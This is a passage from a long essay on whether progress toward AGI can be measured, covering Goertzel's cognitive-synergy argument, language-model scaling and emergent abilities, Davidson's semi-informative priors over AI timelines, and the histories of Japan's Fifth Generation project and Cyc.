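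Russell Wallace said on a mailing list that the mistake was to use a single test. He argued that general intelligence means doing well at many things, so a test of it should contain many different tasks. Goertzel replied that the ranking would depend on how much weight each task got, and that a collection of specialized programs would beat an AGI until the AGI was rather advanced. He didn't think human IQ tests would help either, because people who are good at verbal analogies tend to be good at many other things, but the programs that solved analogies reasonably well had no other useful abilities.

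Wallace had found a real gap, though. Tricky cognitive synergy implies that there is a narrow program for each task, but anyone assembling a collection of these programs has to know the tasks beforehand. Goertzel saw this too. He suggested giving systems a wide variety of unannounced tasks and watching them learn, which he thought was promising but would be complicated. He predicted that most AGI programs would do very poorly on such a test until they reached a critical level of completeness, then make a large jump, which he called the "AGI Sputnik Moment", and then improve steadily.

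That is a different argument from the one in the post. If nobody can game the test, a half-built system's low score is accurate, because the system can't do much yet.

Richard Loosemore, another AGI researcher, agreed with the post but thought the problem was worse. He thought a slightly better system would often need a completely different design, perhaps one that nobody could find, rather than the slightly different one that builders hope for. He expected a team in this position to stop making progress without knowing why. He proposed staying as close as possible to the design of the human brain, since evolution had already found a region of possible designs where small changes bring small improvements. Goertzel agreed that most of OpenCog's modules were also tricky inside, but expected careful analysis and tuning to be enough.

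Loosemore's point counts against those who ask for patience because general intelligence is tricky to build. If intelligence depends on getting the details right, most teams will get some of them wrong. A team with an 80% chance of getting each of ten components right has about an 11% chance of getting all ten right. So trickiness may explain why a good project has poor interim results, but it is also a reason to expect the project to fail.

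Loosemore also suggested judging how a system had learned. He would be interested in a coffee-making robot only if it could show that it had learned the skills that led to making coffee. Goertzel objected that a programmer could build in the finished skill and have the system reveal it gradually. That would be closer to fraud than to ordinary gaming of a test, and an examiner could probably catch it by choosing what the system had to learn next.

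### What could still count against a project

The argument works equally well for a bad project and a good one. Suppose a funder is looking at ten unfinished systems, one of which will eventually work. If all ten were bound to look unimpressive at this stage, the funder can't use their results to find the right one. Good results may not help much either. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), a roadmap that Goertzel helped to write, quotes a warning by John Laird and Robert Wray that a design which meets some of the requirements for AGI may not be extendable to the rest.

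But some evidence still counts. Goertzel and Wigmore's excuse applies only while parts are missing, so a project can no longer use it after finishing every component on its published list. If the builders then say they need another component, the funder should treat this as a failed prediction. Delays count too, because synergy doesn't explain why a component planned for one year took three.

A funder can also test the builders' theory before the system is complete. In the comments, Goertzel accepted that progress is quite measurable for someone who believes in a particular approach. An outsider can use the same measurements without believing in it. If a design relies on synergy between logic and pattern-finding, the two should do better on some task when connected than when separate. The benefit may appear only once five components are connected, as in the last column of the table, but the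 builders should say so before they connect them.

In a 2014 survey of the field, Goertzel still called measures of partial progress "more controversial and problematic" than tests for finished AGI, but continued to look for a general measure. Goertzel and Yu (2014), in *A cognitive API and its application to AGI intelligence assessment*, proposed scoring a system on how well it answers standard queries about the main aspects of humanlike intelligence, and on how compactly it does so. The compactness requirement would count against a collection of specialized programs, but it wouldn't help a half-built system that can't answer the queries.

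### Language models were useful early

Large language models are the obvious comparison for the ten-component illustration. They learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in enormous amounts of text. A model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts on average. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, found that loss falls along a smooth curve as models, data and computing power grow. They estimated that ten times as much computing power lowers the loss by about 11%. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the balance between model size and data, showing that many models were too large for the amount of text they had learned from. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that these "scaling laws" let regulators roughly predict how big an advance a new model would be from the resources that went into it.

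A good predictor of text is also a good compressor, so this is close to the measure that Jordan proposed in 2011. Goertzel was mostly right about the Hutter Prize itself. Its winners have refined existing compression programs, because the rules exclude large language models by limiting computing power and counting the size of the program. But people who measured prediction without those limits found the intermediate progress that he had thought might not be feasible.

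OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, gives the loss of several of its models on the company's own code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could use step-by-step reasoning well. A more recent model, at about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These differences look tiny. A loss of 0.99 is like choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens each time, and a loss of 0.76 is like choosing among 2.1.

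Scores on broad tests also rose in stages. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9% and GPT-4 86.4%, according to Understanding AI. The models became useful in stages too, so a system that falls short of AGI can evidently have a lot to show. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that its staff used early chatbots for short snippets of code from 2023 and, from 2025, agents that could sometimes write entire files. In November 2026 METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training new models on its own. But according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic said that AI was already speeding up the company's research.

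Goertzel and Wigmore were right about part of this history. They thought people might game tests such as answering questions about a story, and Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that by 2018 language models were beating people on a reading comprehension test while being useless for most tasks. In 2020 GPT-3 still scored below specially trained systems on many language tests, so anyone who compared it with the best narrow program on each task would have underrated it. It was remarkable because a single model could attempt so many tasks after seeing a few examples, and Wallace's compound test would have detected this.

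### Whether abilities appeared suddenly

Although loss fell smoothly, some abilities seemed to appear suddenly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed tasks on which small models did no better than chance but models above a certain size did much better. They called such abilities "emergent", and the pattern looks a lot like Goertzel's jump. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) gives multi-digit arithmetic and word unscrambling as examples of emergent abilities.

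Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the tasks. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right with the same probability but gets credit only if the whole answer is right. As its accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 70%, its score rises only from 0.1% to 3%, so it still seems unable to do the task. At 90% per digit the score is 35%, and at 99% it is 90%. When Schaeffer and colleagues replotted results with continuous measures, most of the sudden jumps became smooth curves, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also recounts.

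A graded score will show that a model that gets each digit right 70% of the time has come a long way, which is useful to anyone trying to measure partial progress. But an accountant who needs the right total has no use for that model. Both sides can therefore be right about the same system, since it may have made measurable progress and still offer nothing that a customer would want.

Schaeffer and colleagues allowed that some jumps might be real, and later work has not explained every jump as an effect of scoring. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows formally how a pass mark can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump, and argues that evidence of a new internal mechanism is needed before an ability is called emergent in a stronger sense. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden changes that coincide across several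 continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, and interprets them as a real reorganization inside the model. The models were small, so it is hard to say how far the result extends.

Induction heads in language models are a small example of synergy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an induction head as a part of a model that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it last time. In the simplest case it depends on two parts in successive layers, so a single-layer model doesn't develop one. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2022 that induction heads form abruptly, early in training.

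Nor is loss a complete measure of progress. Nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss, as OpenAI acknowledges. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, among other things. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reports the figures he published, which compare loss with a score that combines many tests:

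| Model | Loss | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o1 and o3 but was less capable than either. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar loss, a measure of error in predicting text. Someone who tracked only loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that time.

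### A route to which the hypothesis does not apply

All of a language model's layers are there from the first day of training, and they improve together, so a half-trained model is not half-built in the sense that Goertzel and Wigmore meant. It is more like a system with ten crude components than one with six finished components and four missing. Training also adjusts every part to fit the others, so nobody has to do the fitting that Goertzel and Wigmore found so laborious in OpenCog. The success of language models is therefore very weak evidence about whether six-tenths of OpenCog should be able to do anything.

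But Goertzel and Wigmore claimed more than this. They extended the hypothesis to systems without separate parts, and suggested that the difficulty of measuring progress was "intrinsic to the subject matter". Language models are strong evidence against that broader claim. Goertzel also predicted a leap from almost nothing, which hasn't shown up in the broad measures so far. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best combined score on many tests grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as before, but the systems were already improving before then. The tests weren't the unannounced tasks Goertzel asked for, so this is only a rough check.

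Language models can already translate, program and prove new theorems without the synergy, which makes it less obvious that a mind needs ten tightly connected components before it produces results. A defender can say that language models are still not AGI because they lack the synergy. That may be true, and most of the experts surveyed in 2026 did expect AGI to take much longer. But a builder who asks for patience now needs more than the argument available in 2011, that any unfinished general intelligence would look bad. The builder needs a specific reason why this design, unlike the most successful one so far, should produce its results only at the end.

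## How much decades of failure should lower the odds

Even someone who draws no conclusions from half-built systems knows that researchers have been trying to build AGI since 1956 without success. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to work out how much that failure should lower the odds. He imagined a person who goes into isolation in 1956 and each year learns only how much effort has gone into AI and that there is still no AGI. He asked what probability this person should have given, at the start of 2021, to AGI arriving by the end of 2036. By AGI, he meant one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money.

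### Laplace's rule

A simple way to start is to treat each year as a trial that either produces AGI or doesn't, with the same unknown chance of success every year. There were no successes in the 64 years to 2020, but the observed success rate of zero isn't a sensible estimate of that chance, because the same method would have ruled out every invention before it appeared.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace dealt with the same difficulty when he asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. He began by treating every possible value of the unknown chance as equally likely, and then adjusted for each day's result. This leads to his rule of succession, which gives the chance of success in the next trial:

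(successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

Using Laplace's rule of succession is equivalent to assuming that the observer had seen one success and one failure before the first real trial. If each year counts as a trial, then after 64 years without AGI the rule gives a chance of 1 in 66 for the next year and about 20% for the sixteen years from 2021 to 2036.

But before the first trial, the rule gives a probability of 1/2. Someone at Dartmouth in 1956 should therefore have put the chance of AGI at 50% within a year and 91% within ten years. Even Simon and Good were not that optimistic. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial, which should not matter: it is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

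Davidson argued that if a rule's first estimate is far too high, its estimate will still be too high after 64 failures. Under the rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will come next year is that it hasn't come yet. People in 1956 had another reason for doubt, since ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. In a shorter summary, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, he compares the mistake to seeing a month-old building and guessing that it will stand for about another month.

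### Two numbers to repair it

Davidson replaced Laplace's starting point with two numbers that the user has to choose. The *first-trial probability*, 1/X, is the chance of success in the first trial, as judged before anyone has tried. The number of *virtual successes*, v, sets how fast failure lowers that chance. The name comes from imagining that the observer has already seen vX trials, of which v succeeded. After n real failures, the chance of success in the next trial is:

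v / (vX + n)

Laplace's rule is the case where X is 2 and v is 1. If the chance starts at 1 in 100 and a hundred trials fail, it falls to 1 in 200 with v = 1, to 1 in 110 with v = 10, and to 1 in 1,100 with v = 0.1. Davidson thought v = 0.1 lowers the chance too quickly, because it gives 1 in 600 after only fifty failures, and fifty years of failure are not very surprising at 1% a year. He thought v = 10 lowers it too little, because a century of failure is somewhat surprising at that rate (the chance of it is about 37%). He preferred values between 0.5 and 1. With v = 1, X is also easy to interpret, since there are even odds of success within the first X − 1 trials.

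The chance of success at some point in the next m trials is simple too when v = 1. The chance that they all fail is

(X + n − 1)/(X + n) × (X + n)/(X + n + 1) × … × (X + n + m − 2)/(X + n + m − 1)

Nearly everything cancels, leaving (X + n − 1)/(X + n + m − 1). The chance of success is therefore:

m / (X + n + m − 1)

Davidson's best guess for X was 300, with one-year trials. With n = 64 and m = 16, the probability is 16/379, or 4.2%. With no failures, it would have been 16/315, or 5.1%. So 64 years of failure lowered the probability by less than one percentage point.

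| Chance of AGI in the first year | Chance within 16 years, before any failures | Chance within 16 years, after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% |
| 1 in 21 | 44% | 16% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1 in 300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

Decades of failure should lower the odds more for people who thought the task was easy than for people who thought it was hard. The second row describes someone who in 1956 gave even odds of AGI within twenty years, which is roughly how the early optimists talked. That person should have become much less confident by 2020. Someone who had started at 1 in 1,000 should hardly have changed their mind, because they had expected 64 years of failure.

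### Leaving room for impossibility

So far the calculation assumes that AGI will arrive eventually if people keep trying for long enough. Suppose someone in 1956 gave a 10% chance to AGI being impossible. If it is impossible, 64 failures in a row are certain. If it is possible and X is 300, the chance of 64 failures in a row is 299/363, or 82%. The failures are only slightly more likely if AGI is impossible, so they raise the 10% to about 12%.

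With Laplace's X of 2, the chance of 64 straight failures is only 1 in 65 if AGI is possible. The 10% chance that AGI is impossible then rises to about 88%. Someone who starts with this X first thinks AGI will probably arrive within two years, and after the 64 failures thinks it probably never will. Their chance of AGI by 2036 is about 2.4%, lower than the 3.7% of the person who started at 1 in 300.

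Davidson ran similar calculations, starting from a 20% chance of impossibility. He took such large swings as a sign that the first-trial probability had been too high, and counted them as a strong reason to keep it below 1 in 20 and a weak reason to keep it below 1 in 100. A skeptic could fairly object that this rejects a starting point because of where it leads. Davidson needed independent evidence about X, and he looked for it in the history of science and technology.

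### How hard AGI should have looked in 1956

He used four groups of comparable cases, or reference classes:

- **Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build.** Davidson listed eleven successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because he had chosen successes, he made a downward adjustment. A conservative reading gave a first-year chance of about 1 in 300, an optimistic one gave 1 in 50, and he thought anything under 1 in 3,000 too low. He gave this class the most weight.
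- **Technologies that transformed work and society.** He counted two good candidates, the beginning of farming and the Industrial Revolution. Assuming that such events are likelier in years of faster technological progress, he got an upper limit of 1 in 130.
- **Other transformative technologies that scientists are working on.** If AGI deserves a decent chance because a field is pursuing it, so do these. Too high a chance for each would predict far more breakthroughs than actually happen. This suggested an upper limit of about 1 in 100, but he put little trust in the number.
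- **Well-known mathematical conjectures.** AI Impacts had found that an unsolved one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. The data were the best of the four, but he doubted that building AGI is much like proving a theorem, and gave this class the least weight.

He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, which gives a 1.5% to 9% chance of AGI by 2036.

The estimate depends mostly on the first class, and not everyone will agree that AGI belongs in it. A supplement to the report, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, requires a technology to be "feasible", meaning that many experts think it will be possible eventually and a reasonable share think it may be possible within decades. Dreyfus would have put AI with alchemy instead. Davidson considered whether the model would have given alchemists too high a chance of success. He answered that it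 needs different inputs for them, with a much earlier start, fewer people working on the problem and a higher initial chance that the goal is impossible. That is reasonable, but it means that the model can't settle whether AI resembles alchemy, because its user has to decide that before choosing the inputs.

### When to start counting, and what to count

The choice of 1956 is also open to argument. Moravec thought early computers were far too weak for their failures to teach much. Anyone who agrees can start counting later in Davidson's model. Davidson tried 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as he thought the brain might have. This raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 9% to 12% if X = 100, but makes little difference if X = 300, because the failures before 2000 had barely lowered the odds.

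Someone could argue for a much earlier start because people have always wanted to automate their work. Counting every year since 5000 BC as a failure cuts the chance to about 0.2%. But Davidson thought a Bronze Age year should count for less than a modern one because it contained very little technological progress. When he weighted years by population, economic growth or technological progress, everything before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the chance with X = 300 was about 3%.

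Counting years also ignores how much work is done in each, so Davidson tried two other kinds of trial. In one, a trial was a 1% increase in the total years researchers had spent on AI. He used percentages because he didn't know, even to the nearest power of ten, how much total effort would be required. American research as a whole had grown by about 4.3% a year, while the number of AI papers had been growing by about 11%, so AI was getting more trials per year than a typical field. This doubled his central estimate to 8%.

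In the other, a trial was a 1% increase in the most computing anyone had used to develop a single AI system. He counted from one dollar's worth in 1956 to GPT-3 in 2020, which cost about $4.6 million. He expected computing to become a hundred times cheaper by 2036, and considered spending of $100 million and of $100 billion on the largest system. His central estimate on this basis was 15%. The estimate was higher partly because he gave half the weight to models that start counting only when developers first used roughly as much computing as a human brain would need for a two-week test run.

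Davidson combined all three approaches, assigned an initial 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and reduced the weight of any approach under which AGI was expected by 2020. The result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with low and high estimates of 1% and 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100, with a range from 5% to 35%.

He concluded that the record of failure up to 2020 tends to keep the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 15%, but does not justify a figure below 5%. Anyone who gives 1% is relying mainly on a belief that AGI would have looked extremely hard in 1956, or on evidence that the model leaves out.

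Davidson's conclusion holds for people who started with moderate expectations, but the record of failure can justify a very low figure for someone whose original expectations were high enough. For example, the person who used Laplace's rule but allowed for impossibility ended up at 2.4%, and nearly all of the fall to that figure came from failure.

### What has happened since 2020

If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the number of failures will be 70, and ten years will remain until the end of 2036. With X = 300, the chance of AGI in those ten years is 10/379, or 2.6%. Almost all of the fall from 4.2% comes from the shorter period, since the chance for the next single year falls only from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370. Davidson's combined estimate also falls, from 8% to 4.6%, if one assumes no AGI by 2025.

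By this way of counting, the years since 2020 are just more failures, even though language models in that time learned to program, reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and began to prove new theorems. A person in isolation, having heard about none of this, would have become slightly more pessimistic.

But that person would have heard about the growth in computing. Davidson's lower spending figure for 2036 was $100 million, and in 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 had cost more than that to train. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 took roughly 70 times as much computing as training GPT-3. That is equivalent to more than 400 successive increases of 1%, over half the number Davidson's lower scenario allowed for the whole period up to 2036. If computing drives progress, opportunities to succeed have been arriving, and failing, much faster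 than his cautious scenario assumed.

In 2021 Davidson thought that evidence about AI systems should lower the estimate for the next few years, because they were not close to humans at tasks such as running a company, writing a novel and doing scientific research. The research example no longer holds up well, and the same kind of evidence now seems to support a higher estimate. The median expert's answers in the 2026 survey imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The definition and the date differ slightly from Davidson's, but most of the gap between the two estimates probably comes from what the experts have seen AI do.

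### Years of research are not rolls of a die

An obvious objection to the model is that research builds on itself. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, however lucky they were, yet the model gives the first year the highest chance of success. One reader of a popular explanation of the model, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, thought the idea of a "first trial" made no sense and called the model useless.

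Davidson agreed that the assumption was unrealistic and discussed it at length in his reply to two of his reviewers, the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. He mainly argued that it makes little difference by now. He tried versions of the model in which AGI requires several separate achievements, each with its own unknown difficulty. In these versions, success is very unlikely at first, becomes more likely for some decades, and then slowly becomes less likely again. He kept the chance of AGI within the first hundred years the same as before, so lowering the chance in the early years raised it in later ones. With X = 300 in the original model, the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred.

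This works only for someone who has no idea how many achievements are still missing. Suppose we know that three unrelated achievements are missing, and that researchers have been failing at each since 1956. Even with Laplace's generous rule, the chance of getting all three by 2036 is 20% × 20% × 20%, or 0.8%. A skeptic who can name three such gaps has a much better argument than one who points to seventy years of failure. But the gaps have to be unrelated, and recent progress makes that hard to assume. Translation, programming and answering questions once looked like separate problems, and researchers made great progress on all of them with a single method.

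Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist who also reviewed the report, thought each breakthrough would change the odds of the next, and that a government hostile to AI or a war between rival countries could change them too. He suspected that ten clever people would think of many more factors. Davidson accepted that his figures were only one perspective and probably left out considerations nobody had thought of.

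### The numbers rest on judgment

The first-trial probability matters more than anything else in the model, and Davidson called all his arguments for it "fairly weak". He thought other people could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more in either direction. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) stresses that the results depend heavily on the choice of reference classes. Another reviewer, the economist Robin Hanson, opened his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by contrasting papers that state their assumptions at the start with papers whose readers have to dig for them.

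Davidson chose X in 2020, knowing that AGI had not appeared, and he has acknowledged that this hindsight may have made his range too pessimistic. If so, he counted some of the failure twice, once when choosing X and again when applying the formula. The founders' confidence is some reason to think that a fair observer in 1956 would have picked a smaller X, though their record as forecasters is a reason not to give it much weight.

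These are good reasons not to take the 8% very seriously. They weaken the conclusion about failure much less, because it comes from comparing the table's columns and holds for any moderately large X. Someone who prefers 1 in 200 or 1 in 600 will get a different chance of AGI by 2036, but will still find that failure so far has reduced it only modestly.

Halpern also objected that a single probability can't show how unsure the person giving it is. He preferred to keep several estimates and choose the action with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how much worse an action turns out than the best alternative. Davidson replied with an invented decision about whether to invest in AI safety research. Investing is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Of five equally credible models, one puts AGI near and four put it far away. Investing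 is worth only 0.6 on average, but its worst-case regret is 1, compared with 2 for not investing. Given the same numbers, a funder who goes by averages would therefore not invest, while one who follows Halpern's rule would.

### When progress can replace the model

Davidson did not want anyone to rely on the model where better evidence exists. If we know how far a project has come and how fast it is moving, we should extrapolate from that, as engineers long did with the number of transistors on a chip. He offered his estimate as a starting point for people to adjust based on what AI can do.

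Goertzel and his critics disagree about whether anyone can measure progress toward AGI. Someone who thinks it can't be measured has little to go on except history and effort, which suggest a chance of a few percent over the next decade or so. That chance is high enough to make AGI worth preparing for, but far too low to support a builder's confidence that success is close. Skeptics who deny that any impressive result shows progress toward AGI have to rely on the same estimate, which doesn't justify near-certainty that AGI is far off.

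### One project instead of the whole field

The odds for a single project are much worse. A project can't succeed without the field succeeding, so its chance can't be higher than the field's. With X = 300 and 64 failures, the field's chance over the next five years is 5/368, or 1.4%. The supplement to Davidson's report counted forty organizations that were actively researching AGI. An equal split would give each about a 0.03% chance, though a rich laboratory with a good method deserves far more than that. But a funder who assigns one small team a 4% chance of building AGI within five years should have a specific reason, because that is about three times the model's estimate for the whole field.

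Failure also lowers the odds more for a single project, because its builders usually promise quick results. Suppose a team expects to finish in about five years. A funder thinks there is a 10% chance that the design can work at all. If it can, the funder accepts the team's schedule and gives even odds of success within five years. In Davidson's terms, that schedule corresponds to an X of 6, with one virtual success.

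| Years of failure so far | Chance that the design can work | Chance of success in the next five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 3.6% | 0.9% |

Five years of failure have cut this project's prospects by almost two-thirds, while 64 years of failure have cut the field's by about a sixth. If the team says at the outset that the work will take fifty years, five years without success will prove very little, but the team will need a funder willing to pay for all fifty.

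## What became of the projects that asked for more time

Funders have sometimes paid for ten years of work toward intelligent machines, and the builders of Cyc have kept going for more than forty. Five cases show what came of such long efforts: Japan's Fifth Generation project, Cyc, the Novamente and OpenCog systems, neural networks as a line of research, and the laboratories DeepMind and OpenAI. None has produced a machine that everyone accepts as AGI, so it is more useful to compare whether the work later led to systems with a wide range of abilities.

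### The Fifth Generation

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982 and gave it ten years. The project employed about 100 young engineers and cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). The planners hoped for computers that could converse, translate and reason with large stores of knowledge, a goal that Ehud Shapiro, a computer scientist who had visited at the start, described as "Knowledge Information Processing". Shapiro recalled in *Report* (1992) that the government also wanted to refute the charge that Japan only exploited other countries' ideas.

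The engineers chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. Given the facts that Hanako is Ken's mother and Ken is Yuki's father, and a rule defining grandmothers, the computer can infer that Hanako is Yuki's grandmother. They planned to build special machines that could make between 100 million and a billion such inferences a second.

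After five years, the engineers had built a workstation for logic programs and were connecting several to work in parallel. By the end, their largest machines made about 150 million inferences a second, within the planned range. But the project had dropped most of its work on conversation and very large knowledge bases and passed some of the language work to a separate project.

In June 1992, the *New York Times* described Japan's Fifth Generation project as "fizzling to a close", in a story that Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. The computer industry had moved in another direction and did not want the technology, so the government offered the software free to anyone. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who led the project, said that critics had called it reckless ten years earlier and now complained that it had missed its grand goals.

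Specialists judged the project more favorably. At an evaluation workshop that month, one speaker after another praised it and urged the ministry to extend it. Shapiro compared the event to "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two officials present. The speakers admired the programming language and the operating system, but some thought the project had spent too much on hardware. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the project for demonstrating that logic could serve as a uniform basis for designing both machines and software. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, called the preparation of the original plan the most valuable part. This was faint praise, since the project had spent $400 million carrying out that plan.

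Many of these judges worked on logic programming themselves, so they were well placed to judge the software but also had a stake in the field's funding. Their praise is compatible with the newspaper's verdict, because the project built good tools for writing logic programs but did not build intelligent computers.

### Cyc

American companies responded to the Fifth Generation project by forming a research consortium in Texas, and in 1984 Douglas Lenat left Stanford to start Cyc there. He had already written two programs with impressive early results. The first, AM, began with 115 mathematical concepts and about 250 rules of thumb, and rediscovered prime numbers. The second, EURISKO, could also invent new rules of thumb. It helped Lenat win a national war-game tournament two years in a row with fleets that experienced players found ridiculous.

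Douglas Lenat's programs AM and EURISKO each made a burst of discoveries and then stopped making them. According to Stanford Magazine's *Wise Up, Dumb Machine* (2002), Lenat concluded from EURISKO that computers that don't know a lot can't learn a lot. He decided that people would have to type in common sense by hand until a machine had enough to learn the rest, and this became the Cyc project. Bar-Hillel had thought it hopeless to supply all the facts needed to understand "The box was in the pen", and Lenat later used nearly the same sentence to explain why Cyc was necessary.

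The plan, which Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, set out, was to encode a one-volume encyclopedia along with everything its writers assumed that readers already knew:

1. A small team would encode about 400 articles, one of each kind, by 1988. The article on coke, the fuel, is three sentences long, but to understand it a reader must know that factories run a process because its products are worth more than its ingredients.
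2. A larger staff would enter the other 30,000 or so articles by 1993, mostly by copying a similar article and editing it. At a paragraph per person per day, this would take about 150 person-years.
3. Engineers would then build products on Cyc and connect other programs to it.

Lenat and his colleagues also specified how they would know if the plan was failing, and few AGI projects have given critics a test as easy to check. In 1985, each new article needed dozens of new common-sense concepts. They expected that after the first few thousand articles, they would need only about one new concept for every ten. If they could not represent every kind of article within a few years, it would be "time to rethink the entire project".

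Lenat estimated that the work would take twenty years and tens of millions of dollars, and put his chances of success at only 10% to 20%, according to a magazine profile quoted in Afflictor's *It Was Just Barely Doable*.

After five years, Lenat reported that Cyc was on schedule and would be ready to learn mostly by itself in about 1995. But around 1990 his team rewrote much of the system in a more expressive logical language. The team had also shifted its attention from what encyclopedias contain to what they leave out. Both changes were sensible, since the old language handled statements about beliefs awkwardly and most common sense is never written down. But because of these changes, outsiders could no longer follow progress by counting new concepts per article.

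About ten years into the project, Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reported that 100 person-years of work had gone into the system, which held about a million hand-written facts and rules. He believed it was nearing the point where it could learn by reading. A few prototypes worked, but he acknowledged that most of the applications he described were "not yet under way". He also called the exact number of facts a red herring, because one general rule about occupations could replace a million statements such as "Surgeons are rarely masons". He was right, but this meant that outsiders could not rely on the number of facts, their simplest measure, to judge the project's progress.

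Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, tested Cyc more directly in 1994 by asking it questions. He found that it contained the fact that soup comes in eight-ounce quantities, but not that people die without food. A mailing-list message, *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, summarizes more of his results. Cyc had the relative sizes of the planets but not their actual sizes, and it had no record that the sky is blue. It seemed able to answer only if somebody had typed in that particular fact. This was one short session, but it tested Cyc on its intended purpose, and the results were much less encouraging than the count of facts.

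Lenat's estimate of what Cyc needed kept rising. In a 1994 interview, *CYC-O*, WIRED asked him why he had gone from one million rules to two million and then four. "We drastically underestimated how ambiguous humans are," he answered, adding that Cyc would need 20 to 40 million more items over the next decade. By 2001 he was predicting that it would have 100 million facts by 2007, with the public's help.

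If Lenat's theory was right, adding knowledge should have become easier as Cyc grew, but the published totals suggest it became harder. The first million facts took about 100 person-years. Stanford Magazine reported that by 2002 Cyc had taken 600 person-years and held 1.5 million facts, so the next half-million took about 500 person-years. The comparison is rough because the staff also did other work and removed duplicates. Still, such evidence should have worried a funder, and it could be collected without waiting for a finished AGI.

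In 2016 Lenat announced that Cyc was essentially done and ready for commercial work (*An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*, MIT Technology Review). He died in 2023. Yuxi Liu's *Cyc* (2025), a long history based on archives, interviews and old websites, reports that the project took $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work to build 30 million rules, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. The company stayed in business for decades, but its known products did much the same work as ordinary business software. Liu also notes that Cyc never competed on public benchmarks. The company is secretive, so an outsider could have missed something, but a system that could educate itself would have been very hard to hide for nine years.

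Some people are more sympathetic to Lenat. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, credits him with being the first to try really hard to make logic-based AI work. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agrees with Lenat that an AI needs a great deal of world knowledge, but regards Cyc as an experiment that showed the limits of logic alone. Language models support the view that an AI needs such knowledge. They have the broad knowledge Lenat wanted, but they got it by reading, which he had thought a machine could not do until people had entered millions of facts.

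Cyc is the clearest test of whether more time helps, because its funders gave it that time. Lenat thought he might need twenty years, and he and his successors have had more than forty.

### Novamente and OpenCog

Goertzel had less money than Lenat. His first AI company collapsed in 2001, and he and several colleagues started again with Novamente. After five years, they had built the simulated pet that learned to fetch and had used some of the software to analyze genetic data. In 2006 he gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)". He thought a determined and well-funded effort might go beyond AGI by about 2016.

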